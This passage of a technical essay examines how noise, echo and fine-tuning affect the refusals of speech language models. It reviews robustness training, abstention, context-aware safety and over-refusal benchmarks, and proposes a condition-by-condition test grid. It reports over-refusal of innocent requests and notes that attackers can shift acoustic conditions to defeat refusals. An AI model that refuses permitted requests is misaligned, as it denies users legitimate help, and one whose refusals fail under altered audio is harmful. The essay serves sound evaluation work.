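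Nobody has reported using this method on refusals. It would need little new labelling because the clean copy supplies the refusals, but the clean copy's mistakes would also carry over to the noisy copy. A model that helps with 3% of harmful requests in clean speech would learn to help with the same requests in noise.

### Disturbing the representation instead of the sound

Nobody can record every noise, so Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rebellion*, trained a model to refuse even when its internal representations shift in the most damaging direction. They began with ordinary training on two sets of examples, one of harmful requests with refusals and one of harmless requests with helpful answers:

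α f(w; D_safety) + (1 − α) f(w; D_benign)

Here w stands for the model's weights, and f is the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the desired response. The number α sets the importance of the safety examples. They then added a shift ε to the representations of the safety examples, with a maximum size of ρ:

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of α f_ε(w; D_safety) + (1 − α) f(w; D_benign)

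The inner step searches for the shift that most weakens the refusal, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses under that shift.

Finding the worst shift exactly would take too long, so they estimated it in one step. For a small shift, the safety loss is roughly

f_ε ≈ f + ε · ∇f

where the gradient ∇f points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The product ε · ∇f is largest when ε points the same way, which gives

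ε* = ρ ∇f / ‖∇f‖

At each training step, the software computes this gradient, adds the shift, computes the safety loss again and updates the weights. Substituting ε* into the approximation gives f + ρ‖∇f‖, so the method penalises refusals that are already unlikely and refusals that a small shift could easily overturn.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio on 1,000 harmful requests, each with reasoning that led to a safe response, and 2,000 harmless ones. They tested it on plain harmful requests and on two kinds of attack, one based on wording and the other on sound. The harmful score is the share of responses that a moderation model judged unsafe.

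| Training | Maths accuracy | Biology accuracy | Harmful score, plain requests | Harmful score, altered wording | Harmful score, altered sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 28.0% | 12.3% | 68.6% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary (ρ = 0) | 36.3% | 43.6% | 0% | 50.6% | 26.3% |
| ρ = 1 | 35.9% | 41.0% | 0% | 13.4% | 1.3% |
| ρ = 10 | 36.3% | 46.1% | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| ρ = 100 | 39.3% | 38.7% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 28.8% |

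Ordinary training was enough for plain requests, so a test with only those would have shown no benefit from the shifts. A shift of size 10 worked best overall and did not reduce accuracy. At size 100, the model gave some unsafe answers even to plain requests, perhaps because the disturbed examples had become too hard to learn from. Giving the safety data more weight did not replace the shifts, since ordinary training with α at 0.9 instead of 0.5 still left a harmful score of 35.4% on requests with altered wording.

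Huang and colleagues didn't test ordinary noise or reverberation. There is some reason to expect a benefit, because noise isn't chosen to shift a representation in the worst direction. In a representation of 4,000 numbers, a random shift typically has only about 1/63 of its length along any particular direction. A model that withstands a worst-case shift of size 10 might therefore withstand a much larger random one. But the shift caused by noise isn't truly random, and nobody has compared its size with ρ. The one-step estimate is also reliable only for small shifts.

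The loss disturbs only the harmful examples, so during training the model never has to give a helpful answer from a disturbed representation. It could learn to treat the disturbance as a reason to refuse. The accuracy tests used clear speech, so they wouldn't reveal this. Adding real noise only to harmful requests would carry the same risk of over-refusal. A developer can reduce this risk by disturbing harmless examples just as often, as NVIDIA's method does if the method applies to all the speech.

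### Noise in harmless training data

Many developers adapt a finished speech model by training it further on their own recordings. Roh and colleagues found that this can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when every recording is harmless. They trained Kimi-Audio on spoken factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed, and then tested it on two sets of harmful requests in clean synthetic speech. They added noise to the training questions in two versions of the experiment.

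| Further training of Kimi-Audio | Harmful compliance, 520 requests | Harmful compliance, 939 requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.62% | 14.16% |
| Clean questions | 87.12% | 26.30% |
| Questions with café noise | 0.96% | 11.18% |
| Questions with traffic noise | 18.46% | 14.70% |

The experiment added noise to the harmless training questions but not to the harmful test requests. It therefore doesn't show whether training on noisy speech protects refusals when harmful requests are made in a noisy place, such as a café.

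Training on clean questions taught the model to answer clean speech more readily, including harmful requests. Training on questions with café noise may have taught it to answer speech in café noise more readily, while barely changing its behaviour on clean speech. If so, the results could hide a problem, because harmful compliance could be 0.96% in a quiet room and much higher in a café. To find out, researchers would have to test both trained models with clean and noisy harmful requests.

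Roh and colleagues instead suggest that café noise made the training questions less similar to the harmful test requests. The test requests have a single synthetic voice, and café noise adds other voices but traffic noise doesn't. Both noises moved the recordings by similar distances in the encoder's representation (0.12 and 0.14), so the direction of the change may matter more than its size. Another possibility is that the model learned less from noisy questions. Roh and colleagues checked whether further training had damaged the models' general abilities, but they didn't check the two versions with noise.

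The 87% figure is also an extreme case. It comes from training on the quarter of the questions whose wording was closest to harmful requests. With a random quarter, harmful compliance was only 5.38%. The rate varied erratically with the amount of data, falling to 2.88% with a random half of the questions and rising to 32.69% with a random three quarters. Roh and colleagues apparently trained each version once, so the difference between café and traffic noise might not reappear in a second run. They call this part of their study exploratory.

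The study gives firmer evidence that further training can make a model lose its refusals without changing what the encoder passes on, since the encoder was identical before and after. For Audio Flamingo 3, part of the loss appeared as a weaker signal along the refusal direction in the language model's later layers. A developer who adapts a model to calls from noisy restaurants therefore can't rely on a robust encoder to preserve refusals. The effect also depended on the format of the training data. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on one set of harmless questions as speech raised harmful compliance from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training it on transcripts of the same questions lowered it to 2.1%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, training on the transcripts weakened refusals more than training on the speech.

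A written instruction to refuse harmful requests reversed most of the damage. After one of the more harmful training runs, it cut Kimi-Audio's harmful compliance on the 520 requests from 65.6% to zero. Roh and colleagues didn't measure whether the instruction also increased over-refusal, but it may well have. *AOR-Bench*, the benchmark of harmful-sounding speech with innocent background sounds, reports that a safety instruction raised over-refusal in most of the models it tested, in some cases to 100%.

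### Teaching a model to abstain

When noise hides a request completely, the model has no basis for answering or refusing. In *AnchorPrompt* (October 2026), Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues taught three speech language models to abstain in such cases. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained only eight vectors, which they inserted between the audio and the written question.

The training data were multiple-choice questions about speech, sounds and music. Each model first answered from the clean recording. Mousavi and colleagues then added white noise at levels from 20 to −20 dB, or silenced random tenth-of-a-second pieces of the recording. If the noise was at −20 dB or the whole recording was silent, the target was "CANNOT DETERMINE". Otherwise, the target was the model's answer from the clean recording, even if that answer was wrong.

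The table shows the range of results across three benchmarks for two of the models. "Written instruction" means asking the model in writing to abstain when the recording gives too little evidence.

| Model and method | Answered when silent | Answered at −20 dB | Declined on clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, unchanged | 36–73% | 20–59% | 3–16% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, written instruction | 17–48% | 9–39% | 16–33% |
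| Qwen2.5-Omni, learned vectors | 0–0.5% | 4–10% | 0–0.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, unchanged | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, written instruction | 99.8–100% | 99.9–100% | 0–0.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, learned vectors | 0.3–7% | 5–13% | 0–0.1% |

Without training, Audio Flamingo 3 answered every question about a silent recording, and asking it to abstain made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-Omni partly followed the instruction, but it also declined more questions about clean recordings. The learned vectors improved both results. A model can therefore learn to abstain without adding needless refusals, at least on multiple-choice questions.

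These tests used the same two kinds of damage that the models had been trained to answer with "CANNOT DETERMINE". Because these are matched conditions, the results don't show whether the models would abstain in a loud café or on a failing phone line.

Mousavi and colleagues tested one unfamiliar acoustic condition, a room with a reverberation time of one second, and measured whether each answer stayed the same as on clean audio. The learned vectors increased agreement in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 4.1 percentage points, and reduced it in the other two, by up to 4.2. Accuracy still fell by 3.3 to 9.0 points compared with clean audio. Some stability therefore carried over to echoes, but it is unknown whether the abstention did.

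For refusals, a bigger problem is that the target depends on how much of the recording is missing and not on which words are missing. Suppose that "help me forge a prescription" lasts two seconds, or 20 pieces, and that "forge" takes up three of them. If the software silences 16 pieces at random, the chance that it removes the whole word is

16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 ≈ 49%

With 12 silent pieces, the chance is 19%. In both cases, the training target would still be the clean response, a refusal, so the model would learn to refuse by guessing the missing word.

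A developer could instead base the target response on which words are still audible, training the model to refuse if "forge" can be heard and to ask the speaker to repeat the request if it can't. Checking this automatically is difficult because a speech recogniser may also guess the missing word, so people would have to listen to at least a sample of the recordings.

### When background sound should change the answer

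Reusing the clean response can be wrong even when every word is audible. If T(x) is an altered version of the recording x, and y is the right response, augmentation assumes that

y(T(x)) = y(x)

This holds for transcripts as long as the words remain audible, because café noise doesn't change what somebody said. It also holds for most harmful requests, since forging a prescription is unacceptable anywhere. But some responses should depend on who is nearby and what is happening.

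In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of speech language models on such cases. In one group of these cases, an adult makes a request that would be fine between adults, such as discussing a violent film, while a child is audible in the background. A good response takes account of the child. Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly about the child to find out whether they had noticed.

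| Model | Recognised the child when asked | Took account of the child |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 91.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni, with reasoning | 96.0% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 39.1% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 64.0% | 32.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 84.5% | 42.5% |

Qwen3-Omni nearly always recognised the child and almost never changed its response. The best text model given a written note about the child scored 99.5%, so a language model can respond correctly once it has the information in words. The speech models had received a general reminder that background sounds might matter, and they would probably do worse without it.

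In another group, someone asks about a sensitive matter, such as a stigmatised illness, while other people can hear. Wang and colleagues wanted the model to warn the user or wait. Gemini-3-Pro did so in 94.3% of cases, but GPT-4o-Audio answered directly in 91.5%. Such warnings would irritate some users, particularly those who had chosen to ask in a café, and Wang and colleagues accept that what counts as private depends on culture. Still, a developer who adds café voices to a medical question and keeps the ordinary answer is unknowingly training the model to ignore bystanders.

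The same issue arises with the speaker's voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on many voices so that it would treat different speakers alike. That is sensible for accents, but a child who asks how to use a power drill, as in one *VoxSafeBench* request, should get a different answer than an adult. GPT-4o-Audio answered all such requests directly.

Varied sound seems to matter less when the risk is in the words. Wang and colleagues made clean and varied versions of requests to repeat or pass on secrets such as account numbers. The varied versions had different accents, ages and emotions, and about 30% had background sound at an SNR of roughly 8 dB. Refusal rates for the varied versions ranged from 4.9 percentage points lower to 1.3 points higher than for the clean ones. Noise could have a larger effect than these figures show, because most of the varied requests had no background sound. If background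 sound caused all of the 4.9-point drop, the refusal rate for the noisy requests would have fallen by about 16 points.

*AOR-Bench* covers the opposite case, in which background sound makes a harmful-sounding request innocent. It has 50 background scenes from farming, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sports, each paired with ten spoken requests. The models also heard the same requests without the background, when a refusal would be right. The benchmark's published scores imply the following refusal rates:

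| Model | Refused, speech alone | Refused, with innocent background |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 90% | 30% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 83% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69% | 49% |
| GPT-Audio | 42% | 43% |

GPT-Audio refused about equally often with and without the background. Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio appear to have used the background well, but it may also have made the harmful words harder to recognize. *AOR-Bench* didn't test whether the models understood the requests in the combined recordings.

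Some of the over-refusal comes from a failure to use the scene. Average over-refusal fell for every model when it also received a written description of the background. Asking a model to work out what was happening before it responded helped too. GPT-Audio's over-refusal fell from 43% to 18%, and Gemini-3-Flash's fell from 31% to 5%. But the benchmark gives no matching results for harmful requests, so these models may simply have become more willing to help with any request. A third method, which subtracted a refusal-related vector from the models' activations, reduced both needless and justified refusals.

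Adding random noise to harmful requests and always keeping the refusal would probably make this kind of over-refusal worse, because the model would learn that background sound never makes a harmful-sounding request acceptable. Removing noise from the training data wouldn't teach the model to take the scene into account either. Wang and colleagues suggest training data in which the right response depends on the speaker, the manner of speaking or the scene. For instance, a developer could include the same harmful-sounding request twice, with a refusal when the background is traffic noise and a helpful answer when it is the sounds of an emergency response. Harmless requests would need the same traffic noise, so that the noise alone didn't predict a refusal.

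Background sound is weak evidence, however, because anyone can play a recording. For requests that could lead to serious harm, a developer may reasonably decide that the model should refuse whatever the background sound, even if it then refuses some legitimate requests.

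## Testing refusals condition by condition

None of these training methods has published refusal rates for ordinary noise, so it is hard to tell how much they would help. A developer could find out by testing a model across a grid of conditions, as Aurora and CHiME do, and counting refusals instead of wrong words. The recordings would be much the same, but refusals are harder to score and each cell of the grid needs far more requests.

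### The grid

The tester starts with harmful requests and gives each one a harmless partner in similar words, such as "help me forge a prescription" and "help me renew a prescription". The same voice speaks both. Software then makes a copy of every recording for each of 12 acoustic conditions:

| Group | Conditions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | nothing added | 1 |
| Seen noise | types of noise used in safety training, at 10 and 0 dB | 2 |
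| Unseen noise | types kept out of safety training, at 10 and 0 dB | 2 |
| Reverberation | measured rooms with reverberation times of about 0.5 and 1 second | 2 |
| Channel | a telephone line; lost packets | 2 |
| Combinations | unseen noise in a room; unseen noise on a telephone line; all three | 3 |

"Seen" noises have to mean those used in safety training, because nobody can list the noises in the millions of hours of audio used to train a modern encoder. Only the developer knows which noises the safety training included, so an outside tester would have to merge the seen and unseen groups.

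*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study of speech recognisers, gives a usable method for making the copies. It adds noise at 20, 10, 5 or 0 dB, or convolves the speech with a measured room response from one of three ranges of reverberation time. It then cuts each copy to the original length and scales it to the original energy, so that duration and loudness stay the same across conditions. For refusals, the tester should first add a second of silence to the end of every recording, because the cut would otherwise remove the echo of the last word.

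The noise levels should include one at which nearly all the words remain intelligible. *TELEVAL* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, scored 11 speech language models separately at six levels of background babble. Qwen3-Omni scored 71.0 without noise, 65.0 at 10 dB, 61.3 at 0 dB and 34.7 at −5 dB. If refusals fell sharply at 10 dB, mishearing would be an unlikely explanation. At −5 dB, the test would mostly show whether the model asks the speaker to repeat the request.

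The harmless partners help catch a model that refuses whenever it hears noise. OpenAI's general guide to testing real-time voice systems describes a similar failure in a customer-support bot. The bot's developers had many test cases in which it should transfer the caller to a person and almost none in which it shouldn't. The bot scored 98% on the tests but transferred nearly every caller in trial use.

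Simulated copies would still miss effects like the quiet talkers on the CHiME-3 bus, so some of the requests should come from people speaking in real cars, kitchens and stations.

### Checking comprehension in every cell

Each cell also needs a measure of how many requests the model understood. *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*, by Parloa, a company that sells voice agents, describes two ways to get one. For GPT-Live-1, Parloa used the model's own transcript of what it heard. GPT-Realtime supplied no such transcript in Parloa's set-up, so Parloa had it repeat the information back.

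Both methods have problems with harmful requests. A safety-trained model may decline to repeat "help me forge a prescription", and the tester would wrongly record that it hadn't understood. A transcript can also look perfect because the model guessed a missing word. OpenAI's guide lists this as a way for a test to pass by mistake.

The partner requests make guessing easier to detect. If noise covers the verb, a model that guesses "renew" from context will write it for both recordings, and a model biased toward harmful interpretations will write "forge" for both. Counting a pair as understood only when the model gets both verbs right removes most lucky guesses.

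Evaluators also have to measure comprehension separately for each type of harm. Ivry and Watanabe found that two versions of Whisper made noticeably more errors on unsafe speech about self-harm than on most other categories, even when the speech was synthetic and clear. If noise widens that gap, self-harm will make up a smaller share of the understood requests in a noisy cell than in the clean one.

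For each cell, the tester would then report the share of requests the model understood and, among the understood harmful ones, the shares that it refused, answered harmlessly, answered harmfully or asked the speaker to repeat. The tester would calculate the over-refusal rate from the harmless partners. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) already presents results by the speaker's emotion in a similar layout. It gives rates of non-refusal and unsafe answers for neutral speech and five emotions, along with a typed baseline and the average and spread across emotions.

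### The training experiment

A developer could use the same grid to find out whether refusals need their own noisy training data. They would train four versions of one model, adding noise and echo to the safety examples, to the other speech, to both or to neither. The table shows how often each version might comply with harmful requests it understood, in noise it wasn't trained on. The figures are invented to illustrate two hypotheses.

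| Data with added noise and echo | If robust hearing is enough | If refusals need noisy examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| Safety examples only | 5% | 3% |
| Other speech only | 2% | 7% |
| Both | 2% | 2% |

Most developers already train on noisy speech and want to know whether to degrade the safety data too, which they can decide by comparing the last two rows. The row with noise only in the safety examples is the only one missing from the simpler three-run comparison. It would show whether the model had learned to treat noise itself as a reason to refuse, in which case it would score well on harmful compliance but very badly on over-refusal.

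All four versions should start from the same encoder, train for the same number of steps and use the same underlying recordings. Neither kind of added noise must include the test noises. The encoder has probably been trained on plenty of noisy audio already, so the experiment would measure the value of adding more noise during later training. The results might differ with a weaker encoder.

Each version also needs several training runs, because Roh and colleagues' results for Kimi-Audio were so erratic. Three runs of each version would make 12 models to test.

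### How refusals differ from word errors

Harmful answers are harder to study condition by condition than recognition errors because there are fewer of them. A recogniser with a 5% word error rate gets 130 words wrong in 520 five-word requests. A model that complies with 2% of the same requests gives about ten harmful answers, and when those are split among 12 conditions, most conditions have one or none.

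The worst condition also matters more than the average, because someone who wants harmful help can change the condition, by moving to another room or calling on a worse line, and will keep using whatever works. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests in 11 conditions and 20% in the twelfth, the average is 2.6%, but that person can choose the condition where the rate is 20%.

If a voice model's refusals fail in one rare condition, anyone who discovers that condition can exploit it. Speech recognition has no close equivalent, because people who want an accurate transcript try to avoid noise. A recogniser may therefore still be a good product even if it does badly in a rare condition.

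The rate in the worst condition is hard to measure, however, because which condition comes out worst depends partly on chance. If the true rate were 2% in all 12 conditions, and each were tested with its own 500 requests, the highest measured rate would average about 3%. The tester should therefore retest the worst condition with new requests before reporting its rate.

### How many requests a cell needs

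NVIDIA's voice model refused all 520 of the clean synthetic requests it was tested on, but zero failures doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)⁵²⁰

The chance of seeing no failures in 520 requests falls to 5% when the true failure rate is about 0.58%, which is the 95% upper bound (roughly 3 divided by the number of requests). A perfect score is therefore compatible with one failure in about 170 similar requests. If the 520 requests had been divided evenly among 12 conditions, each condition would have had about 43, and a perfect score in one condition would leave an upper bound of about 7%.

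Comparing two conditions takes more requests. Suppose that harmful compliance is 2% in clean speech and 4% in noise. With different requests in each condition, the number needed per condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, n is about 1,140. Only requests that the model understood count toward n, so if it understands only 60% of requests in noise, the tester needs about 1,900 noisy requests.

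Using the same requests in both conditions can reduce this a lot. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and a model that complies with one of them in clean speech will probably comply in noise as well. Because such requests don't show the effect of noise, a paired test counts only the requests whose outcome changed, and checks whether more changed for the worse than for the better.

In the most favourable case, every request that fails in clean speech also fails in noise, and another 2% fail only in noise. If noise made no difference, each change in result would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of six changes all going the same way would then be 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3%, which is below the usual 5% limit. For five changes, it would be 6%. To have an 80% chance of seeing at least six, the tester needs about 390 requests.

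| Overlap between failures in clean speech and in noise | Fail only in noise | Fail only in clean speech | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2% | 0% | 390 |
| Three quarters of clean failures recur | 2.5% | 0.5% | 590 |
| None beyond chance | 3.9% | 1.9% | 1,140 |

Even in the last row, the tester writes 1,140 requests instead of 2,280, because both conditions use the same requests. Close paraphrases of one request shouldn't count as separate requests, since they tend to fail together.

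A model that samples its words at random may also give different answers to the same recording. Running the clean recordings twice shows how often this happens, and the changes seen with noise have to be compared with that rate.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-Live

OpenAI's July 2026 system card compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind the older Advanced Voice Mode. The comparison uses one set of prompts from users who agreed to share their recordings and another that OpenAI wrote from its safety policies and converted to speech. Higher scores mean safer responses.

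| Category | Real users: older model | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: older model | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
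| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users, followed a similar pattern. It scored 0.94 on real users' prompts about illicit behaviour, compared with 0.60 for its predecessor.

OpenAI built the real-user set around cases in which the older models had given poor answers. The scores therefore do not estimate how often GPT-Live fails in use, and the comparison probably overstates the new models' improvement.

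In the card, OpenAI explains why results on the two sets can differ. The synthetic prompts are clear tests of policy, including rare cases. Real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing after a refusal. OpenAI says that good synthetic results show that safety training transfers to clear, constructed risks, but that these results may not carry over to real use. It does not mention acoustics as a reason.

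Content seems to affect the scores a great deal. The older model did better on real prompts than on synthetic ones in all six shared categories, including by 33 points on mental health. If real recordings are noisier, noise can't have caused that gap. GPT-Live-1 did better on real prompts only in mental health, and worse in three categories.

It is unclear whether the model received the audio itself in the real-user test. The card describes the procedure as "We then transcribe the audio, generate the model's response", followed by a safety evaluation. The transcript may have been only for the graders, but if the model answered from it, noise could affect the answer only by changing the transcribed words. The heading calls the tests "voice-native", which makes it more likely that the transcript was only for the graders.

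The number of prompts is also missing, but GPT-Live-1's drop on emotional reliance wasn't statistically significant, which suggests an upper limit for that category. If graders marked each answer as pass or fail and OpenAI used the usual 5% threshold, the category had at most about 300 prompts. Dividing them among 12 acoustic conditions would leave at most about 25 in each.

Internal and external testers also tried to make the models misbehave, with the surrounding safety filters switched off. They began with a version that had no safety training and ran two more rounds as the safeguards improved. The areas they covered included "audio-specific perturbations", childlike voices, impersonation, scams and self-harm. OpenAI concludes that the later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but doesn't describe the perturbations or give results for them.

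The product runs separate checks on what users say and what the model answers, and these checks can interrupt the reply or end the call. Noise may affect the checks differently than it affects the model, so a grid should show results with and without them.

### Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon both advertise robustness to noise, but neither gives refusal rates by acoustic condition in the documents below. In *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Fortin and Schaeff (2026) say that Google's model completes more tasks in noisy places because it better separates speech from traffic or television. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), gives results for conversation, reasoning and calling software functions, but no refusal rates. For risks and mitigations, it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

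Google's safety tables for related models leave out audio. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* both have rows for text prompts, multilingual prompts, image prompts, refusal tone and unjustified refusals. The figures are changes from an earlier model, so they don't give absolute rates even for text.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) is more open about noise, acknowledging that the translation model may not ignore all background sound. Google has since released newer conversational models. Fortin and Schaeff's *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (2026) announced the September release of Gemini 3.8 Live, and TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026) reported the December release of Gemini 4 Live.

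Amazon supports its claims with word error rates (WERs). Its first Nova Sonic report, from 2025, says the model makes significantly fewer errors than competitors in noisy and distant recordings. On the AMI office meetings, Amazon's later report gives Nova 2 Sonic a WER of 29.7%, compared with 37.8% for the first version and 35.9% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. The AMI figure averages close and distant microphones, so it doesn't show the difference between them, as a grid would. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Sonic* adds that the model handles background noise and telephone speech better.

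Amazon describes tests of the first Nova Sonic across speakers' ages, genders and accents, as well as attempts to provoke harmful answers with both text and speech. The Nova 2 report says internal tests "confirm consistent rejection of unsafe prompts". Neither report's main text gives a refusal rate for the voice model, in clean speech or in noise.

Developers may have such figures and prefer not to publish them. People with bad intentions could use a table of refusal rates by condition to find where the system refuses least often. That is a fair reason not to name the weakest condition until the developer has fixed it, but the developer could still publish the refusal rate for that condition and let outside testers see the rest.

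### Cost and a smaller grid

The computing cost of testing 12 conditions is modest. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Realtime Voice AI for Translation, Transcription, and Task Handling* gives the price of GPT-Realtime-2 as $32 per million audio input tokens and $64 per million output tokens. If a request takes 100 tokens and the reply 600, one exchange costs about 4 cents. With 1,140 harmful requests, 1,140 harmless ones and a comprehension check for each, 12 conditions need 54,720 exchanges, which cost about $2,300.

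*AudioGuard* provides suitable requests in a benchmark of 4,275 unsafe English items and 4,275 harmless ones designed to be easily mistaken for unsafe. The benchmark includes only items on which three annotators agreed, so it probably has few borderline requests, which may be the ones that noise affects most.

The larger expense is people's time. OpenAI's general guide recommends listening to between 1% and 5% of test sessions in full. If each session lasts 30 seconds, listening to 5% of the full grid would take about 23 hours. Recording people in real places would take even longer.

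A smaller team could start with five conditions:

- clean speech
- unseen noise at 10 dB
- a room with a reverberation time of about half a second
- a telephone line
- unseen noise at 0 dB on a telephone line

The refusal test can omit noise types seen in training, because they matter mainly for the training question. It should still include noise combined with a different microphone, because on Aurora-4 the two together caused far more errors than their separate effects suggested.

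With 400 harmful requests and 400 harmless partners, this grid needs 8,000 exchanges and costs about $330. It would usually detect a large problem, since a rise in harmful compliance from 2% to 8% takes only about 200 understood requests to detect, even if failures in the two conditions are unrelated. It could easily miss a rise from 2% to 4%, and even a perfect score in one cell would leave an upper bound of about 0.75% on the harmful compliance rate. The team could run the grid before every release and use larger samples only for conditions that look worse than clean speech.

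Much of the software is already available. OpenAI's evaluation guide for GPT-Live comes with code that replays a request in seven versions: clean, noisy, telephone, background speech, echo, packet loss and a "realistic" setting. The code lets the assistant answer, ask for clarification or refuse, and records which it does. The guide includes one case that calls for a refusal, in which a caller keeps asking a restaurant's assistant to cancel another customer's booking. But that case is in the simulated conversations, and the acoustic examples are ordinary bookings. A developer would have to add harmful requests paired with harmless ones, and a grader that can tell a refusal from a request to repeat.
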